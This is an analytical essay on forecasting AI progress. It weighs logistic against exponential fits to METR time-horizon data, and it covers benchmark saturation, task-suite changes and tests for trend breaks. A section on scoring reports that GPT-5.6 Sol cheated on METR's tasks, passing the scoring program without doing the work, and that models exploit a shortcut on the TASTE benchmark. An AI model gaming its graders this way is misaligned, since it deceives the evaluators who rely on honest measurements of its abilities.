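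A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the date of that point implies an approximate ceiling. tdo (2025), a LessWrong user, lists METR's original estimates in *tdko's Shortform* as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Doubling these estimates would put this curve's ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

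Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, because they thought that the training of models to reason before answering had extended a trend that was otherwise ending. The horizon h is

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is the capability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

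They support this with a theorem about several technologies whose effects multiply, where each technology follows an S-curve and the inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, keeps growing at a declining rate until the last one, and then levels off. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates add up, and each technology contributes its full rate while it is young and almost nothing once it is mature. With three equal technologies, the total growth rate falls from 3 units to 2, then 1, then 0.

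In this simplified version, growth can slow down but never speed up. METR estimated a shorter doubling time when it used only newer models, and the theorem alone cannot explain this speed-up. The two-part model can produce one because the 1 in its formula means that reasoning adds little to the horizon while γ₂ · r is small, then a lot once it is large.

### How the fit weighted the models

Ge and colleagues compared the models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

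| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

These errors are in task time, not its logarithm, so the models with the longest horizons dominate the result. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. A curve that gives it 8 minutes is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that is 10% too low for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, adds 188. If the errors were in logarithms, GPT-4's would count more than 40 times as much as GPT-5's.

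The single logistic curve was fitted to minimise the same error that the table reports, so it ranks first mostly because it closely follows the last few models. Their horizons had risen by roughly equal numbers of minutes, as they would in the middle of an S-curve. METR's line is at a disadvantage in this comparison because METR fitted it to the logarithms of the horizons.

The last row is another reason not to read the table as a ranking of shapes. A model with two exponential parts should fit at least as well as a single exponential, since it can reproduce one by setting γ₂ close to zero, but its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks rather than to the horizons, and this difference evidently matters a great deal.

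Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also acknowledge that they tested every model on the data used to fit it, and that their own models have more parameters than METR's. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, keeps that caveat and still places the inflection point in the past, but its full title replaces the earlier question with a flat claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

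METR rejects logistic fits, saying that growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found that a curve that levels off and three others fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts.

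Whether a trend has an inflection point at all depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the difficulty of the tasks models can do rose at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards, and an analyst could mistake the slowdown for the start of a plateau.

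### What METR measured next

Two of the later measurements already existed when Ge and colleagues published their paper, but their data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart seven weeks before the paper's date and GPT-5.2 five days before it.

| Model | Date METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes (January 2026 estimate) |
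| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR made these estimates with a larger set of tasks than the one behind the logistic fit, which raised some horizons. Lee gives GPT-5 about 3 hours, up from the original 2 hours 17 minutes. Raising the implied ceiling in the same proportion puts it between 4 and 5 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above that ceiling. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours. METR considers none of them reliable, but even the lowest is far above the ceiling.

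These results refute the single logistic curve. Time horizons did not level off at three or four hours, and their growth had not passed its midpoint in June 2025.

The two-part model has to be tested on data from after about 3 July 2026, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until then and levelled off only afterwards. Time horizons had already outgrown both forecasts by that date. If GPT-5's 3-hour horizon had doubled every 207 days, the longest horizon would have reached about 9 hours by early July, but Claude Mythos Preview's had been 16 hours or more since the spring.

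The evidence from after July also counts against a plateau, but less directly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* about METR's November update. According to the update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. METR had again added new tasks, which could explain some of the jump. Less than five months had also passed since the two forecasts diverged, too little time to observe a gradual levelling-off.

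Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) disputes how far such results apply outside benchmarks. It reports that the time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That would be a slower trend on a different kind of work, not a plateau at the level Ge and colleagues' curve implied.

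### Successive S-curves

The broader idea behind the two-part model still holds. Long exponential trends often consist of several technologies, each of which levels off as another takes over. For example, jets took over the airspeed record as propeller aircraft approached their limit, but the current record of about 3,500 km/h has stood since 1976 because nobody has paid to develop a faster successor. Epidemics can also level off and then grow again within a few months. According to *Forecasting*, cumulative COVID-19 cases in the United States followed two logistic steps between March and July 2020, so a curve fitted to the first step would not have predicted the second.

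If AI progress has this structure, it will continue only as long as developers keep finding new methods on the scale of reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that whether they will cannot be determined from the data and has to be judged from knowledge of the field. But the idea is hard to test in this general form, because its supporters can attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough and a halt to the lack of one.

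A forecast that splits a trend into separate S-curves becomes testable when it names the technologies in advance and gives a date at which each will level off. Ge and colleagues did this for reasoning. Measuring new models both with and without reasoning would be a fairer test than using the combined horizon, because it would track the parts separately. If horizons without reasoning flattened after late 2024 while those with reasoning kept rising, the decomposition would be right even though the predicted date for reasoning was wrong.

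Progress on different kinds of tasks could also follow different curves. Newsroom America attributes much of the gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which a computer can't check in this way, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Continued gains in coding and mathematics are little evidence about when progress on tasks like evaluation design will start.

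### Levelling-off that forecasters expected too early

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that forecasters often place the bend of an S-curve at the time of writing. His main example is Ge and colleagues' fit. He also cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off while the rates kept falling.

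His third example is solar power. Using charts by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra, Alexander describes how successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. The agency presents its scenarios as the consequences of stated policies and other assumptions, not as forecasts, so they are not direct evidence of what the agency expected. Readers who used them as forecasts would still have been wrong year after year. Growth was also less regular than the constant yearly rate Alexander describes. Installations were almost flat in 2018, after China cut its subsidies.

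Sandberg and colleagues give further examples. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 and predicted 14.12 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed for decades.

Alexander and Sandberg and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the error, so the cases cannot show how common it is. The opposite mistake occurred in the 2000s, when Intel and the industry's roadmap projected that processor clock speeds would keep rising shortly before the trend ended. Comparing how often the two errors occur would require collecting S-curve forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then scoring all of them.

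### Forecasts with an independent ceiling

An S-curve is much easier to fit when the ceiling comes from outside the data. Dividing y by the remaining distance to the ceiling and taking the logarithm gives

log(y / (L − y)) = k · (t − t₀),

which is a straight line. With L known, the forecaster only needs its slope and position. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies this to power generation, where no technology can supply more than a country's total output.

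The geologist M. King Hubbert made a well-known forecast of this kind in 1956. He drew a bell-shaped curve for yearly US oil production, which makes cumulative production an S-curve. The area under the bell had to equal the total amount of recoverable oil, which he took from estimates of the country's oil resources instead of inferring it from past production. He forecast that production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels and around 1970 if it was 200 billion, and it peaked in 1970.

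Hubbert's forecast got the date right only for the larger of his two estimates, and it depended on which oil counted as recoverable. Producers later learned to extract oil from shale, and American output passed its 1970 level in 2018. Hubbert also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising.

According to a rule of thumb from the epidemic literature, S-curve forecasts become reliable once a series has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule only if independent evidence establishes the ceiling, because otherwise a forecaster cannot know whether the series has passed that point. Time horizons have no known ceiling, and the ceiling on benchmark accuracy is only a limit of the test. Money and power limit the inputs to AI, but the longest task that AI could complete with a given amount of compute is uncertain.

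### Estimating from age alone

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who think nobody understands the causes of a trend. Under this law, a process is expected to last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993.

Suppose that a trend has lasted t years and that today is a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and its total length is t/u. The trend lasts at least x more years if t/u is greater than t + x, which means that u must be less than t/(t + x). Therefore

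P(lasting at least x more years) = t / (t + x).

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. Setting the formula to one half gives a median remaining life of seven years. Alexander calls this an average, but the mean of this distribution is infinite. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the trend ends within ten months and a 10% chance that it lasts at least another 63 years.

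The result depends heavily on the start date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, rapid growth in training compute | 14 years | 13% | 14 years |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024, first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

Alexander counts a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If progress really sped up in 2024, then under his rule the current trend is two years old and has an even chance of ending by 2028. A return to the older, slower trend would count as an end, even though horizons would still be growing fast. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to specify whether it is meant to predict a slowdown or a plateau.

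The assumption that people ask at a random moment in a trend's life is also doubtful. More people ask how long a trend will last as it becomes famous, so a typical asker is likely to ask late in its life. The formula then overestimates how much time the trend has left. Sandberg and colleagues recommend caution with Gott's argument and cite two critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves.

The formula also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end soon as it ages. The chance of ending within the next year is one in eight for a trend that has lasted seven years and one in fifteen for one that has lasted fourteen. A trend that depends on spending that keeps multiplying may instead become more likely to end, because each year of growth makes the next one harder to pay for. By 2001, clock speeds had been rising for about 30 years, so the formula would have given a 14% chance that the rise would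 end within five years. It did end, and engineers who knew that leakage was increasing had reason to estimate a higher chance.

Alexander offers the formula only for people who treat AI as a black box, and asks anyone who predicts an earlier end to explain their model. Forecasters who have studied compute know something about the trend's causes. Someone who accepts Nesov's argument that spending will stop growing after 2028 should expect a slowdown sooner than the formula's median of 2033. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research might predict that the trend will end because progress speeds up, an outcome that Lindy's law does not distinguish from a slowdown.

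## How the measurement can create or hide a plateau

Whether AI progress appears to slow can depend on the test used to measure it. Once models can answer nearly all of a test's questions, their scores level off no matter how fast they are improving. Scores can also keep rising on a test that covers only the tasks models do best, even after progress on other tasks has stalled.

### FrontierMath from launch to ceiling

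In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. The best model at the time solved about 2% of them. The post *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's guess that the hardest problems would resist AI for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 even harder problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

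The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key can create a plateau by themselves. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 90%, and scores level off there as models improve. But the corrections explain little of the rise between the two Tier 4 scores, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the others.

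Further progress can hardly show up on Tier 4, because gains in accuracy shrink near 100%. On a logistic curve, the gain in capability that raises a score from 4% to 50% raises a score of 97.6% only to 99.9%, a difference of one problem out of 43. Luck can hide even that difference, since a model with a 97.6% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score about a third of the time.

Scores on most benchmarks follow a similar curve, with a flat start, a steep middle and a flat end. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI #195* that this happens because the easiest and hardest questions in a typical benchmark differ less in difficulty than its designers believe, so models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a short time. The shape of the Tier 4 curve is therefore weak evidence for either an acceleration in its steep middle or a plateau at its flat end.

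Combining results from different testers can also produce a plateau. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model solved 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later reported about 10% for o3. The two may have tested different versions of the model or allowed different amounts of reasoning. An analyst who compared OpenAI's figure for o3 with Epoch AI's 25% for GPT-5 would have seen no progress in eight months.

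### Too few long tasks

METR's tasks cover a much wider range of difficulty than most benchmarks, from seconds of human work to about 30 hours. But only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite it used through most of 2026 take people 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated".

To estimate a model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Suppose an analyst had only the five longest tasks, and success fell with task length as steeply as in the earlier example for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that solved four of them instead of three would then have an estimated horizon about three times as long. If it solved all five, the data would set no upper limit on the horizon. METR fits its curve to all 228 tasks, so a single result changes the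 estimate less. But the short tasks provide little evidence of how quickly success declines beyond 16 hours, which is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

Ten attempts at one long task provide much less information than single attempts at ten different ones, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A curve like METR's would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

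The human completion times are also less certain for long tasks. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks in its suite, so it used an expert's estimate for those. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that this is more common for long tasks. Errors in the estimates for long tasks mainly affect the horizons of the newest models. If the estimates are too long, those horizons also come out too long and the trend appears to accelerate. If they are too short, the trend appears to slow down.

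METR sensibly reported an uncertain result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". However, an analyst who plotted each later model at 16 hours would draw a plateau caused entirely by the task suite.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR obtained three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. In these attempts, the model found a way to pass the scoring program without doing the work as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours when they were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

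Each of these choices can bias the result. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out avoids bias only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, but a model may well cheat most when it is stuck.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, it is slightly shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 four months earlier, and the frontier looks flat. If it is 270 hours, the frontier has grown more than 20-fold in those four months. The two values are about four and a half doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

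### What changes with a new set of tasks

METR can restore its test's range by adding harder tasks, but new tasks can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR's new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

METR's new tasks lowered its estimate of the original GPT-4's horizon from about 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate of GPT-5's from 2.3 hours to about 3.6. The models came out 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them fell from about 6.2 months to about 4.9. Over the whole period since 2019, the old and new suites both gave a doubling time of 196 days. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both calculations.

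METR's update of 20 November 2026 changed the suite again. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which they describe in their title as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks, for which the human times are estimates, according to Newsroom America. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, down from about four months on the earlier chart, which means tenfold growth a year instead of eightfold. The January revision changed the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by more than this, so the new figure is weak evidence that progress sped up. It is better evidence that the apparent limit at 16 hours came from the old suite.

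*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. The reanalysis adds the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Including uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
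| Including failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Overestimating all human times by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Suppose the people who did ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-hour tasks would have been on the same tasks. A tenfold increase in the measured horizon would then be a twentyfold increase when measured against workers of constant skill. A measured doubling time of four months would become about three, so the chart would understate the rate of progress.

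### Work that a computer cannot grade

Most capability tests use tasks that software can score, because evaluators have to grade thousands of attempts. These are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

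In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, which gives a success rate of zero. That is as uninformative about growth as a score near 100%, because the designs could improve for several generations before the staff found one useful, and the measured rate would stay at zero throughout.

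Grading judgment also requires the graders to agree on what good judgment is. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which measures taste in AI safety research, has a shortcut that models can use. Zvi reports that scores without the shortcut have been declining over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have fallen below chance. The scores alone don't show whether newer models have worse research taste or simply disagree with the researchers who wrote the answers.

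### Is every doubling an equal step?

The straight line on METR's chart is easiest to interpret if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In METR's model, the logarithm of the odds of success falls along a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t).

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the AI model's capability, and β is a slope shared by all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can curve but cannot decrease. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

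The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To check for overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They tested both the formula above and a more elaborate version that gives every task its own difficulty. Both were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincide.

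A hypothetical example shows how a flat range can distort a trend. Suppose capability rises steadily and horizons normally double every six months, but doubling a task's length between 2 and 30 minutes adds only a quarter as much difficulty as doubling it elsewhere. Horizons would go from 2 to 30 minutes in about six months instead of almost two years. After that they would return to doubling every six months, so steady progress would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

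Most of this distortion seems to be absent from METR's published chart. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α to fit the chart, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line passes through the flat range and spreads the models there more evenly than a correct conversion to minutes would. The published horizons therefore track estimated capability well but can be inaccurate as task lengths, at least for models in that range. This makes it hard to attribute the recent acceleration on the chart to the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise.

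The problem could return with longer tasks. Their data end at 30 hours, and they see no reason for f to stay straight beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in capability could produce a large jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while capability keeps improving.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more radical objection that benchmark data may only be able to rank models. If so, the data cannot show whether progress is accelerating or levelling off, because stretching one part of the scale and compressing another preserves the ranking but changes the shape of the curve. The objection also applies to Nguyen and Fithian's α, because its scale depends on the assumed logistic formula. Human time at least has a meaning outside the test, since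 completing a task that takes a person twice as long saves twice as much labour, however difficult the task is for AI.

How long a task takes humans also predicts AI success much less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two correlated only weakly on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant work.

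### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people read METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much human knowledge work. Data from inside AI companies offer a partial check on that reading, although they mostly cover AI research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared those data with benchmark horizons at 80% success. For the newest models, he estimated the horizon from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon.

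| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Gap to the benchmark estimate | Implied benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33x | about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41x | about 6 hours |

Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the tools the models used.

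Much of the gap could come from different definitions of task length. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, a 16-minute task there could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would reduce the gaps from 33x and 41x to about 3x and 4x. Ten is the upper end of the range, though, so the true correction is probably smaller. The benchmark estimates are also uncertain because they extrapolate to horizons that METR's old suite could not measure well.

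Failures unrelated to task length can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of workplace tasks are certain to fail because of unclear instructions or broken tools. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks. With the slope used earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, this makes the 80% horizon one-fifth as long. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but its success depends on how many he has identified.

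These differences mainly affect the level of the workplace horizon. Naam also argues that this horizon grows much more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the growth rate matters more for forecasts than the level. In November OpenAI published estimated success rates for its research tasks from March to October 2026, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Applying METR's logistic curve to these rates gives a rough horizon for each month. The calculation below places each group at the midpoint of its time range on a logarithmic scale.

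| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's tasks, the 50% success horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The odds of success rose more on the longest tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became less steep. Naam's claim of slow progress therefore depends heavily on his choice of the 80% threshold. That threshold is reasonable for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but the 50% figures show substantial progress in the same seven months.

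The 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 30% rather than 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. Still, the 16-minute result agrees with Naam's estimate and with OpenAI's earlier finding that success on 15-minute tasks stayed near 80% through July.

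Changes in the work that researchers delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and coding tasks, and monitoring's share fell from 70% to 50%, the overall success rate would drop from 63% to 52% without any change in the models. METR avoids this problem within each version of its suite by giving every model the same tasks.

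Other errors have the opposite effect. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If OpenAI counts some of that work as successful, its success rates are too high. Benchmark horizons may also show real gains that outpace improvements in practical ability. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) notes that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to practical use.

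A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is in level or in growth. Going from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes about five doublings. Models inside OpenAI would get there around the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, but in 2034 if each takes 19 months. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to choose between these dates, and Google has published figures for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

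## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

When several new AI models in a row fall above or below a trend line, an analyst has to decide whether the trend's slope has changed or the models are just scattered around the old line. Statisticians call a change in slope or level at a particular date a break, and they have standard tests for one.

### One line or two

The test compares two descriptions of the same data. One is a single straight line, y = a + b · t. The other lets the slope change by an amount c at a date T:

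y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − T).

The bent line always fits at least as well, because setting c to zero gives back the straight one. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than an extra parameter would usually produce by chance. One common measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n.

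Here n is the number of AI models in the data, k is the number of fitted parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the line. The analyst chooses the description with the lower BIC. With 20 models, each extra parameter adds 3.0 to the BIC, so a second slope starting at a date fixed in advance is worth including only if it reduces RSS by at least 14%. If the analyst also picks the date that fits best, the date counts as another parameter, and RSS has to fall by at least 26%.

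Another approach is to divide c by its standard error. For a date fixed in advance, the usual threshold is 2 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. Analysts who try many dates and keep the best one will exceed it much more often. With ten independent tries, they would find at least one false break 40% of the time. (Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so real tries are not independent.)

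The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for such searches in 1993. If a single parameter may change at any date in the middle 70% of the record, the threshold rises to about 3 standard errors. His tables assume data without a trend, so for AI progress it is safer to simulate. An analyst can generate thousands of series with no break, using the real release dates and scatter, then search each one for its best break to see how large a break can appear by chance. The stricter threshold also applies when an analyst tests only one date but chose it because a model released then looked impressive.

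### How much data a change needs

Suppose that the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 15 points a year, that analysts know this slope exactly, and that releases scatter around the line by 1.5 points. Progress then halves to 7.5 points a year. An analyst who fits a line to the releases after the change gets a slope with a standard error of

SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where σ is the scatter, tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. For evenly spaced releases, the 7.5-point change comes to the following number of standard errors:

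| Releases since the change | Spread over 4 months | Spread over 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

With three releases over four months, the standard error is 6.4 points a year, almost as large as the change. A test with a threshold of 2 would detect only about one in five such slowdowns. With eight releases over a year, it would detect nearly all of them, or about 95% with a threshold of 3. The longer period improves detection much more than the extra releases do.

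The example is optimistic because it assumes that one model's deviation from the line has no effect on the next model's. Farmer and Lafond modeled technology costs as a random walk, in which deviations accumulate. In that case, the standard error of a slope measured over one year equals the yearly volatility, regardless of the number of releases. If that volatility were 3 points, a halved slope would be only 2.5 standard errors from the original slope after a year.

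The result also depends on whether the new line has to start where the old one ended. If it does, the change in slope estimated from the three releases in four months is 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.2. But a one-off jump in level would then look like a change in slope, and much of the disagreement about Anthropic's recent models comes from that ambiguity.

### Epoch AI's study

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two measures it built for the test. It built one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine learning problems.

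It fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a straight line;
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line with at most one bend, where BIC decides whether the bend is worth including;
- five curves that can steepen over time, from a slightly accelerating line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. Before comparing the results, it chose errors over the next six months as its main criterion, to balance testing real forecasts against having enough data. This procedure needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, since a curve that fits noise will predict badly.

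The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. However, several of the steepening curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The curves' forecasts differ far more for the coming years than for the six months over which Epoch AI tested them.

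WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in trend.

The split between the two lines also cannot show whether longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning or more compute at answer time caused the speed-up, because all three arrived within a few months of one another. Epoch AI checked its rankings by dropping observations and seeing whether another curve ranked first, a method it describes as approximate rather than a formal statistical test. The idea of splitting the data by reasoning came from looking at recent progress. Testing on later data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it,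 because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, only about a year and a half before the study.

### Doubling times and the starting year

METR's January 2026 figures show how much an estimate can depend on the starting year. They all come from the same table of time horizons:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
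| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the faster rate as a sharp upward turn that began with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. METR's 89-day figure does not support that timing, because it is an average over models since the start of 2024 and METR published it before its estimate for GPT-5.2.

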